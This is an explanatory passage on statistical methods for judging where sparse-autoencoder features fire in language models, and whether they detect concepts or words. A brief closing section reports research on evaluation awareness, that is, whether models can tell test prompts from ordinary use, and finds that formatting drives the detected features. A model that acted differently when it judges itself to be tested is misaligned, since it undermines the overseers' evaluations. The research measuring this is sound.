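When a feature doesn't fire anywhere in a prompt, every share is 0/0. Software often replaces such results with zero, which wrongly implies that the feature fired somewhere other than the name. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* discarded images for which one of its explanation methods returned only zeros, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* leaves features that never fired out of its entropy plots. Researchers can likewise leave silent prompts, those where the feature doesn't fire, out of the average share, as long as they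 also report how many there were, since the average doesn't show this. If a feature fires in four of ten prompts, with a span share of 0.8 each time, its average share is 0.8 without the silent prompts. Counting them as zeros lowers the average to 0.32, which wrongly suggests that most of the activation falls outside the name.

A feature can also fire in a prompt but not at any eligible position. If it fires only on "neighbour", that activation should be recorded, but the prompt provides no evidence about where the feature responds to beekeepers.

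### Which scores to report

A useful record of one prompt lists the feature's activation before the name, on the name, between the name and the last token, and on the last token. These four values should add up to the total activation across the prompt.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total activation | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum and its position | 8, "keeper" | 9, full stop | 2, "keeper" and "she" |
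| Share before the name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Span share | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share between name and last token | 0.08 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Final-token share | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Normalized entropy, eligible positions | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Tokens in the name / eligible tokens | 2 / 8 | 2 / 8 | 2 / 8 |

The shares show where the activation falls, and the entropy shows how evenly it is spread. A feature like C needs both, because a share of 0.60 between the name and the last token could also come from a single spike on "left". The total helps readers avoid overinterpreting faint traces, and the token counts let them recalculate the scores for a prompt of a different length. The span ratio is optional and most useful for features that keep firing at a steady rate. It should use eligible tokens only.

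Some features will fit no single pattern. A feature that fires at 5 on "keeper" and 5 on the full stop has a span share and a final-token share of 0.50 each, and a normalized entropy of 0.33. Its mean over the prompt is 0.77, the same as B's and C's. The Russia feature that Zhang and colleagues traced, which fired on the country's name and again on later function tokens, would have roughly this kind of profile.

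## From many prompts to a verdict on a feature

A record like this describes one sentence, but a claim about where a feature fires has to hold for many. Suppose a researcher writes ten prompts that name a beekeeper early, each with eight eligible tokens, two of which spell the name. This gives 80 activations but far fewer than 80 independent pieces of evidence, because tokens in the same prompt share a context. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector.

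Pseudoreplication means treating related measurements as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils* gives the example of a butterfly that lands on one plant species and lays 50 eggs, then lands on another and lays 50 more. Counting each egg as a choice gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.60 for its preference for the first species, but the butterfly chose only twice, when it landed, and counting landings widens the interval to 0.01 to 0.99.

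Each prompt counts as one observation, so it needs its own score before any averaging. Adding up activations across prompts lets one strong prompt dominate. If nine prompts each have a total activation of 10 and a span share of 0.83, and a tenth has a total of 100 and a span share of 0.10, the average share is 0.76. Pooling all the activation first gives 0.45.

Prompts can be related too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error tripled when he treated the questions on a passage as a group. Prompts from one template form a similar group. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard correction, which multiplies the variance of the average by

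1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their scores. With 40 prompts from four templates and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 40 prompts are worth about seven independent ones. Spread over ten templates, they would be worth 16. New sentence frames therefore add more evidence than new names in old frames.

### Firing rate and the distribution of scores

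An average span share that leaves out silent prompts should be reported with the firing rate, the fraction of prompts in which the feature fires at an eligible position. A feature can look clear on the texts that activate it and still miss many similar ones. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts resembling each feature's activating examples, then checked whether the feature fired. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples, so the failures were not due to poor texts.

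Firing rates depend on the activation threshold. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) counts only activations above the median of all positive activations in the SAE, which gives much lower rates than counting every activation above zero.

The average can also hide how the scores vary. Here are two imaginary features with the same averages:

| | Span share in each prompt | Final-token share in each prompt | Average span share | Average final-token share |
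|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.83 in five prompts, 0.10 in five | 0.08 in five prompts, 0.90 in five | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| E | 0.47 in all ten | 0.49 in all ten | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Feature E divides its activation between the name and the full stop on every prompt, while feature D fires on only one of them in any given prompt, so D's average describes none of its prompts. Ten prompts are few enough to print or plot every score. If D's two groups correspond to two templates, the next step is to investigate how those templates differ. In larger sets, a gap between the mean and the median is a useful warning sign. For one model and layer, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports a mean token concentration of 0.40 but a median of 0.27, because a minority of highly concentrated features raised the mean.

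### A rule with five outcomes

The decision rule below turns these scores into a verdict. It uses only prompts that name the concept early and continue past it, with the same number of eligible tokens in each. Prompts that only imply the concept, don't involve it, or use its name in an irrelevant sense serve as controls. All shares are fractions of the activation at eligible positions, and a prompt is active if the feature fires at at least one of those positions.

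| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Too rarely active | Fewer than 60% of prompts are active |
| Identity-span | Span share is at least 0.6 in at least 70% of active prompts |
| Final-token | Final-token share is at least 0.6 in at least 70% of active prompts |
| Diffuse | Both shares are below 0.6 and normalized entropy is at least 0.8, in at least 70% of active prompts |
| Mixed | None of the above |

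With eight eligible tokens, a perfectly even trace would give the name a share of 0.25 and the last token a share of 0.125, so 0.6 is well above both. An entropy of 0.8 corresponds to about 5.3 equally active tokens. Features D and E are both mixed, and the verdict should include whether the mixture occurs within prompts or between them. "Too rarely active" means these prompts can't settle the question. The feature may still fire reliably on something narrower than beekeepers.

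The cut-offs are conventions, and 0.5 or 0.7 would be just as defensible as 0.6. This is a reason to fix them before looking at any scores. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* uses the term "vibration of the effect" for how much a result changes with arbitrary choices in the analysis. Researchers who try several choices and keep the most favorable one will report effects that aren't there.

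After scoring, the researcher can move the cut-offs to see whether the verdict changes. Suppose a feature is active in all ten prompts, with span shares of 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.76, 0.68, 0.64, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Neither of the two lowest shares is enough to change the verdict to anything other than mixed.

| Span share needed | Prompts that reach it | 6 of 10 required | 7 of 10 required | 8 of 10 required |
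|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | Identity-span | Identity-span | Identity-span |
| 0.6 | 7 | Identity-span | Identity-span | Mixed |
| 0.7 | 5 | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

The original rule gives identity-span, but four of the nine combinations give mixed, so the feature should be reported as borderline. *From Packets to Patterns* (2026), which applies an SAE to records of network traffic, did a similar but larger check with 42 pairs of thresholds. Ten of its twelve most robust features changed at most one of their labels across all 42 pairs.

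Adding a condition can affect how many features qualify more than changing a numerical cut-off does. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features in GPT-2 small that respond to a single vocabulary item. They found 7,171 with their loosest criteria and 4,227 after raising both numerical cut-offs. When they also required the item to be a complete word, only 364 remained.

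### How often chance would produce the pattern

Even a feature with no connection to beekeepers will sometimes peak on the name. Suppose its highest activation is equally likely to fall on any of the eight eligible tokens. The chance that it falls on the two-token name is 2/8, or 0.25. Over ten independent prompts, the probability of at least h hits is

P(at least h) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(10−k), summed from k = h to 10,

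where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from ten. For a single feature chosen in advance, six hits would be fairly convincing, with a probability of about 0.020. But researchers often scan a whole SAE. The last column below assumes 16,384 features that all fire in every prompt.

| Hits required | Probability for one feature | Expected false finds among 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.020 | 323 |
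| 7 of 10 | 0.0035 | 57 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.00042 | 6.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.000030 | 0.48 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.00000095 | 0.016 |

Most features don't fire on most prompts, so the real numbers would be smaller. If only 500 features fired in all ten prompts, requiring six hits would yield about ten false finds. Correlations between features don't change these expected numbers, but they make the actual count more variable, because related features tend to succeed or fail together.

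*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how running many tests can produce false positives, using a language model with random weights. When the model processed 300 film-review sentences, parts of its activity correlated with sentiment at the usual 0.05 level. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these particular results. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish when the statistics were left uncorrected.

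Requiring ten hits out of ten is one correction, but it rejects any real feature that misses once. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values of m features from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, and keeps the first k features. Here q is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept, which is the average proportion of false finds among the features kept. With 16,384 features and q = 0.1, a scan that keeps 50 features can include p-values up to about 0.0003.

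Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the same rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that imitate their correlations but carry no extra information about the label. A feature passes if it predicts the label better than its copy by a large enough margin. Of the 512 most active features in one layer of the small model Pythia 70M, 129 passed a test for sentiment at a target rate of 10%. The guarantee depends on how well the copies match the features' distribution, which Enkhbayar approximated with a bell curve. SAE activations fit a bell curve poorly because they are never negative and mostly zero, so the 10% is approximate at best. The test also doesn't show that the other 383 features are irrelevant, since a real but weak feature can fail it.

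### Shifting the traces

The figure of 0.25 assumes that the peak is equally likely to fall at every position, which isn't true of real traces. Some features fire more on nouns, others fire more on punctuation, and a massive activation can put the peak on the full stop. Lubana and colleagues found that as a text goes on, vectors grow more complex and their correlations with earlier tokens change. If a feature for meaningful words peaked on the name half the time, its chance of six or more hits in ten would be 0.38 instead of 0.020. About 16 of 16,384 such features would hit the name all ten times.

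A permutation test replaces the uniform assumption with the feature's own traces:

1. Calculate the average span share over the active prompts.
2. In each prompt, rotate the activations at the eligible positions by a random number of places. Values that run off the end return at the beginning, and the name stays where it is.
3. Recalculate the average span share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say R, and calculate p = (1 + number of shifted averages at least as high as the real one) / (1 + R).

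Feature A from the previous section has activations of 2, 8, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 at its eligible positions. Its eight possible rotations give totals of 10, 9, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3 on the name. Only the original reaches 10, so p is 1/8, the lowest possible value for one prompt of this length. Ten such prompts have over a billion combinations of rotations, so the number of repetitions, R, limits how low p can go instead. For only one feature out of 16,384 to pass the Benjamini–Hochberg test at q = 0.1, R must be at least 163,839.

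Shuffling the activations individually would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 8 and the 2 both land on the name in 1 of 28 shuffles, so A's p-value from a single prompt would drop to 0.036. Shuffling breaks up runs of activity and so counts one event as two. Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings of brain cells. *A Probabilistic Framework for Decoding Behavior From in vivo Calcium Imaging Data* recommends circular shifts because they preserve the structure of each recording and give more conservative results. Romano and Tirlea (2020), in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series*, show that ordinary permutation tests for correlation over time can have the wrong error rate even in large samples when the data are dependent.

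Rotation has its own problems because it puts the full stop's activation next to the start of the name, which never happens in the text. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) notes that a rotation test is strictly valid only if, without a real effect, every rotation is equally likely. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, avoids the wrap-around by sliding a long series past a shorter segment of another. His conservative version requires one series to behave the same way throughout and needs at least 19 shifts in each direction to reach the 0.05 level, far more than an eight-token window allows.

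The shift test is therefore still an approximation, though a better one than the uniform calculation. It also can't show why a trace lines up with the name, and a feature for nouns or for the beginnings of sentences could pass easily. The matching absent prompts help with this problem. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the activation on "goalkeeper" from the activation on "beekeeper". If the change of occupation made no difference, each result would be as likely to be negative as positive. Ten pairs have 1,024 possible combinations of signs, so the probability of ten positive differences would be about 0.001. That result would tie the activation to the word or the concept, while the shift test deals with its location.

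The shift test can't support a verdict that a feature is diffuse, because rotating a trace leaves its entropy unchanged. That verdict requires another comparison with the absent prompts, this time over all eligible positions.

### Confidence intervals from a few prompts

A bootstrap interval shows how precisely ten prompts measure an average, which a p-value doesn't. The method draws ten prompts at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average, usually thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Each draw has to take a whole prompt, and if several prompts share a template, it should take all of them together.

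For feature D, the bootstrap interval runs from 0.25 to 0.68. D's span share is always either 0.83 or 0.10, and both values fall outside that interval, so reporting an interval does not replace showing the distribution.

Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and known true scores. Intervals from the bootstrap and from the standard formula based on the normal distribution both missed the true score more often than they should have, especially in the smallest tests. If every answer is correct, both methods give an interval of zero width. The simulations used right-or-wrong answers, so the error may differ for span shares.

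For proportions, such as the firing rate or the fraction of prompts with a certain label, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed proportion, n the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Prompts with the label | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.17–0.69 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.40–0.89 |
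| 10 of 10 | 0.72–1.00 |
| 28 of 40 | 0.55–0.82 |

A feature that just meets the 70% requirement with ten prompts might show the pattern on fewer than half of all such prompts. With 40 independent prompts, that becomes unlikely. Ten prompts are enough for screening features, but a published verdict needs several times as many unless nearly all the prompts agree.

### Choosing features on one set and scoring them on another

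All these calculations assume the researcher didn't use the same prompts to find the feature. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes selecting and testing on the same data as circular analysis, or double dipping. In the scan above, about 323 features reached six hits by chance. All 323 would look localized if they were scored again on the same ten prompts. On ten new prompts, they would average 2.5 hits each, and only about six of them would reach six hits again.

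*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) split 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training SAEs, 20% for selecting features and 20% for testing them. For each SAE, it selected the 150 features with the highest selection scores. All of them were above its threshold, but the paper doesn't present this as a finding because picking the top scorers guaranteed it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, also selected features on one set of 7,063 prompts and based every estimate on a separate set of 1,755.

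Top-activating texts cause a more specific bias. Each is selected for one very high activation, so its trace usually has a taller peak than a typical trace. Suppose a feature fires at 8 on the word "beekeeper" but at 2 on every token of a passage that describes the work without naming it. The list would contain only texts with the word, and the feature would look purely identity-span.

The list can also suggest a meaning where there is none. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on BERT, an older language model. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top texts for individual coordinates of the model's vectors, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A coherent list is therefore weak evidence that a direction is special.

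Sampling from the whole range of activations reduces the bias. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tests each explanation on ten texts from each tenth of a feature's activation range, plus 100 texts where the feature doesn't fire. Explanations written from only the texts with the strongest activations were more specific but missed more of the weaker activations. The same sampling would show whether a feature fires at a different place in the text when its activation is weaker.

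Held-out natural text may contain too few examples of a rare concept. When *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* ranked features by selectivity, the top tokens of the twelve highest-ranked features appeared only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for its tests. Researchers can avoid this shortage by writing new exemplar prompts, provided they do so before seeing how the feature responds to the first set.

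## Telling a concept feature from a word detector

Shift tests and goalkeeper sentences can tie a feature's activation to the mention of a beekeeper, but they can't distinguish a feature for beekeepers from a feature for the word "beekeeper". The two could have identical traces and span shares in "The beekeeper closed the gate and went home." They should differ in other texts, where the concept feature should also fire on "apiarist" and the word feature should fire on "beekeeper" used as a password.

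### Features for a single vocabulary item

Cho and colleagues searched for the purest word detectors, features that respond to one vocabulary item and its variants. They analyzed 3.9 million features from six models, using data from Neuronpedia, a website that lists the tokens on which each feature is most active. From the top 20 tokens for each feature, they calculated two scores:

gap ratio = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

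lexical purity = entries for the most frequent word / 20

Here v₁ and v₂ are the highest and second-highest activations on the list. Purity ignores capitalization and leading spaces, and in practice also groups forms with the same stem, such as "follow" and "followed". If a feature's top two activations are 10 and 6, and 14 of its 20 entries are forms of one word, its gap ratio is 0.4 and its purity is 0.7.

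A feature counted as single-token if its gap ratio was at least 0.3, its purity was at least 0.6 and its top token was a complete word. The last rule would reject a detector for "beekeeper" because it peaks on "keeper", which is only a piece of a word here. A low count of single-token features therefore doesn't mean that a model has few word detectors.

The gap ratio is also weak evidence by itself. To see what chance would produce, Cho and colleagues used a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1. With 20 shares, the 99th percentile of the gap ratio was 0.77. Their cut-off of 0.3 is lenient because random shares can easily exceed it, although they call it conservative because it is well below 0.77. In the simplest version of the distribution, where every combination of shares is equally likely, about 35% of random draws would reach 0.3. The test must therefore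 rely mainly on the other two rules.

Evidence that isn't part of the scores gives better support. Neuronpedia's machine-written explanation contained the top token for 64% of the selected GPT-2 features, compared with 8% of the others. The average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the embedding of its top token (the vector the model starts with for that token) was 0.67 for the selected features and 0.39 for the others.

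#### Differences between layers and SAEs

In GPT-2 small, 331 of the 364 single-token features were in the SAE at layer 0, where each vector contains only a token and its position, and another 17 were at layer 1. In Gemma 2 2B, single-token features were spread across all 26 layers, with no more than 6% of them in any one layer.

The two counts used different methods, however. For Gemma, Cho and colleagues compared each feature's decoder direction with the embeddings of all tokens and calculated the gap ratio from the 20 closest matches. They kept features that were in the top 1% of their layer by this score and had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the closest token. This method can select at most 1% of a layer's features, which probably explains why six of eight SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had almost the same proportion of single-token features, between 0.92% and 0.99%.

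The method used to identify single-token features also affects comparisons between SAE families. Based on activations, these features were 46 times as common in the GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B as in the LlamaScope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Cho and colleagues attribute the near-zero LlamaScope count to a conversion after training that changed the SAEs' activation rule. Based on decoder directions, the difference is only about twofold, with single-token features making up 0.55% of the GemmaScope features (3,759 of 688,128) and 0.27% of the LlamaScope features.

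#### Removing the word features

Cho and colleagues then ablated the single-token features they had identified from decoder directions and measured the change in the logit of each feature's word. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, the logit fell significantly more than when they ablated random features of similar strength.

Most of these effects were small. With GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. Only 13% of the features for ordinary nouns changed their word's logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of the features for numbers. Ablations in early layers changed the final output less than those in late layers, but disturbed the layers above them 4–16 times as much.

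The results also depended on the SAE. After each ablation, Cho and colleagues read the word's rank directly from the same layer. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 62–71% of features in the Gemma 2 models and 96–98% in the models with LlamaScope SAEs, where other features seem to carry much of the same information. For the token "al" at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing one SAE's feature lowered the logit by 0.38, and removing another's lowered it by 2.72. The activation rule alone doesn't explain such differences. When SAEs differed mainly in that rule, the two types ranked in the opposite order from the one the broader comparison had suggested.

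Selecting features whose directions resemble a word's embedding could lower that word's logit almost automatically. To check this, Cho and colleagues used control features whose directions were as close as possible to the same embeddings. The single-token features still did significantly more damage in eight of nine comparisons, though close matches were rare among the controls.

A feature for the concept of a beekeeper should also make the word "beekeeper" more likely, so even a large drop in that word's logit wouldn't distinguish it from a word detector. A drop confined to that word, with "hive" and "honey" unaffected, would be better evidence of a word detector.

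### Taking the context away

A more direct test is to give the model the word by itself. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, ran every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary through the model after a start token and recorded which features fired strongly. They estimate that 35–45% of the features in a widely used set of SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. At layer 8 of 12, 76% of the features fired on at least one token presented this way.

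Cho and colleagues' 364 features are only 0.12% of the GPT-2 features they examined. The figures are so far apart because Cho and colleagues required one complete word to dominate, whereas Dooms and Wilhelm also counted features that respond to several words, such as one for "weeks", "months" and "years". The larger figures are best treated as upper limits on the share of word detectors, because a feature that fires on an isolated word may also respond to many other things. For example, a feature for beekeepers should fire on "beekeeper" even without any context.

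Dooms and Wilhelm attribute these features to an imbalance in the training text, where some short sequences are over a million times as common as others. A token's vector also stays close to the vector the same token has without context. Even in the last layer, the vector at the end of a prompt was closest to that token's vector without context more than 20% of the time. An SAE can therefore remove much of its error by using features for common tokens.

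Their remedy is a lookup table with one vector for each vocabulary item, which changes the reconstruction to

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_lookup(t),

where t is the current token. The encoder works as before, so researchers can still record traces in the usual way. Fewer than 5% of the features in these SAEs fired strongly on a single token. In a blind comparison of 20 features per SAE, the average score for complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 out of 5 with one common design, though Dooms and Wilhelm warn that the sample is small.

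They also measured how much context a feature needs. Starting with the text that activated the feature most, they gave the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on, until the activation came within 10% of its maximum. Here is how the test might work for "After checking the hives, the beekeeper", with illustrative activations at "keeper":

| Text after the start token | Feature for "keeper" | Feature for "beekeeper" | Feature that needs the hives |
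|---|---|---|---|
| keeper | 6.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| beekeeper | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| the beekeeper | 6.7 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| After checking the hives, the beekeeper | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

All three features look the same in the full text. The shorter versions show that the first responds to a piece of the word and that the third depends on context. The second could still represent either the word or the concept.

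### Inserting a feature's favorite words elsewhere

The reverse test puts the words into an unrelated text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applied it to features that seem to represent reasoning but could instead respond to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" or "therefore". The researchers used six models and two datasets of written-out reasoning, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions.

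1. They took 1,000 extracts of reasoning and 1,000 of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's maximum activation in each extract.
2. They ranked the features by how well these maxima separated the two kinds of text and kept the top 100.
3. For each feature, they found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning text, along with the best pairs and triples of tokens.
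4. They inserted some of these into 500 web extracts and compared the feature's maxima with those from 500 unaltered extracts.

The main measure in steps 2 and 4 was Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. If a feature's maximum activation averages 5 in reasoning text and 3 in web text, with a standard deviation of 2.5, d is 0.8. In each of the 14 main configurations of model, layer and dataset, the selected features had an average d between 0.675 and 1.043, so they separated the two kinds of text well.

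The researchers tried eight ways of inserting the tokens. Some placed three tokens at the start, scattered them or substituted them for random words. Others used two pairs or one triple, or kept some of the words that usually came before a token. The strongest effect determined each feature's class:

- **Token-driven:** d of at least 0.8, with p below 0.01.
- **Partially token-driven:** d from 0.5 to 0.8, with p below 0.01.
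- **Weakly token-driven:** d from 0.2 to 0.5, with p below 0.05.
- **Context-dependent:** d below 0.2, or p of at least 0.05.

Choosing the best of eight attempts favors larger effects, but with 500 extracts in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a d of 0.2.

The paper reports that 45–90% of the features responded at least weakly across 22 configurations. That range fits the 14 main configurations, and the other eight, which add models and ranking methods, widen it to 43–96%. The size of the effect varied greatly:

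| Model, layer and dataset | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27, mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16, mathematics | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19, general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13, general | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

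In Gemma 3 4B, inserting three tokens often had a large effect. In Gemma 2 2B, 43 features responded but only one did so strongly, so "activated by a few tokens" usually means a weaker response there than in Gemma 3 4B.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, nearly the 558 found in reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 in reasoning text. A few features with very large activations may account for most of the apparent match in averages.

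Adding any out-of-place token might change a feature's activation, and a comparison with unaltered text can't rule this out. Inserting equally common tokens that don't normally activate the feature would measure that effect. This control is especially important for tokens inserted at the start of a text, where position features and massive activations can interfere. In the same Gemma 3 12B configuration, inserting tokens at the start was the most effective method for 69.7% of features.

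Injecting a word into unrelated text gives results that are harder to interpret for a beekeeper feature than for a reasoning feature. Adding "wait" to a recipe doesn't turn it into reasoning, so a reasoning feature should not fire on the word. Adding "beekeeper" to a tax guide does make the text mention a beekeeper, so either a concept feature or a word detector could fire, as in the password prompt. The result is more informative if the feature doesn't fire, because that rules out a simple word detector.

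#### Why token concentration gives a different answer

Token concentration is the share of a feature's activation that comes from its thirty strongest tokens. The average for the selected features ranged from 0.40 to 0.71 across the main configurations. In Gemma 3 4B, concentration was lower in the middle layers than near the bottom or top.

Judging by the two extremes, high concentration does not predict a strong response to injection. The configuration with the lowest average concentration, layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B on mathematics, had 90 features that responded to inserted tokens. The one with the highest, layer 27 of Gemma 3 12B on general questions, had 64.

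A feature can fire on very few words and still need the right context. For example, a feature that fires on "first" only when somebody is planning would have a high concentration but might not fire on "first" in a sports report. Concentration shows which words a feature fires on, and injection tests whether those words alone are enough to make it fire.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

The context-dependent features went through another test. The researchers defined a genuine reasoning feature as one that meets three conditions:

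- It fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text.
- It doesn't fire on other text just because the text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- It stays active when a paraphrase changes the wording or style but keeps the logic.

Researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, each feature's top tokens, strongest examples and traces, and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then tried to write non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. Non-reasoning text counted as a false alarm if it exceeded half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini could write five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three successes of each kind.

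The main experiments tested 248 features this way, and none met the definition. One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired when a text divided a task into parts, with words such as "separately" and "individually". Instructions that Gemini wrote for ironing shirts activated it, but a paraphrased explanation of multiplication shortcuts did not. Several other features fired on first-person planning, such as "First, I need to", whatever the plan was about.

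#### Does failing make a feature merely lexical?

These results count against the label "reasoning", but they don't show that the features detect words. All 248 had already shown little response to inserted words. Gemini's descriptions mostly concerned grammar or how a text was organized, which usually depend on how several words are arranged.

Some of the paraphrases also changed more than the wording. In one original, the writer works out that a problem about stickers requires subtraction. The paraphrase gives the method without showing anyone working it out, so a feature for planning aloud should stop firing there. The ironing instructions have the opposite problem, because they contain an ordered plan and some people would count following one as a simple kind of reasoning.

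The standard is also demanding. Gemini needed only three successes of each kind in up to fifty attempts, and Tian and colleagues found that even highly interpretable features can fail to fire on texts that closely resemble their usual examples. Running the same search on features already accepted as concept features would show how many pass. If almost none did, the reasoning features' failure would be much less informative.

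The paper limits its conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. It doesn't rule out features that combine a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning, or information about reasoning spread across many features. It also tested steering with three features. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one feature left accuracy unchanged and the other two lowered it. On a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. These drops don't show what the features represent, because strong steering can damage an answer in many ways.

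A beekeeper feature that fails a strict test should get a narrower label. It might fire on "beekeeper" and "apiarist" but not on a description of someone lighting a smoker beside a hive. Such a feature doesn't cover everything to do with beekeeping, but it clearly responds to more than one word, so "explicit mentions of beekeepers" would be a fair label.

### Why sparsity might favor words

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* also includes a theorem about why an SAE might keep a verbal cue and lose the reasoning that accompanies it. It starts with a simplified vector for reasoning text:

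h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ stands for a recurring cue, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g is a random mixture of k − 1 other directions and represents the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. Its average squared length is 1, so b sets its overall strength. All the directions are perpendicular to one another.

The SAE chooses the activations z that minimize

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

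where the columns of W are the k directions. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute activations. Because the directions are perpendicular, the best solution treats each one separately. It moves every component towards zero by λ/2 and removes those smaller than λ/2.

The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2. The rest of the vector is spread over k − 1 directions, each with a typical size of only b/√(k − 1). As k grows, more of these components fall below λ/2 and disappear. The theorem limits the expected sum of their squared activations to

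b² × 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. With 100 other directions, u is 2, and at most 5.4% of their original squared length survives. With 400 directions, u is 4, and the limit is 0.007%. The paper proves a similar result for SAEs that keep only the largest activations.

The researchers present the theorem as motivation for their experiments. It assumes that the SAE already has exactly the right directions, so it doesn't describe how training finds them. It also assumes that reasoning varies like a bell curve, which real reasoning may not do, and that the cue has one stable direction but the reasoning doesn't. If a model represented beekeepers with one stable direction across many wordings, the same calculation would predict that the SAE keeps it. The theorem therefore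 explains how a word detector could arise but gives no reason to assume that a particular feature is one.

### When the feature detects the format

Two sets of prompts can also differ in formatting. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied whether open models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. In a small experiment with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, they looked for the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two kinds of prompt. Most of these features tracked formatting. A probe could distinguish the prompts, but no single feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's direction.

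They treat this experiment as exploratory, but another of their tests shows how much format can matter. It used 5,733 prompts from Devbunova (2026), which combine two formats, benchmark and casual, with two contexts, test and ordinary use. Gemma 2 9B Instruct had distinguished test transcripts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.676. On the new prompts, where format no longer revealed the context, its AUROC dropped to 0.508. It scored above 0.9 on test prompts in benchmark format but close to zero on ordinary prompts in the same format.

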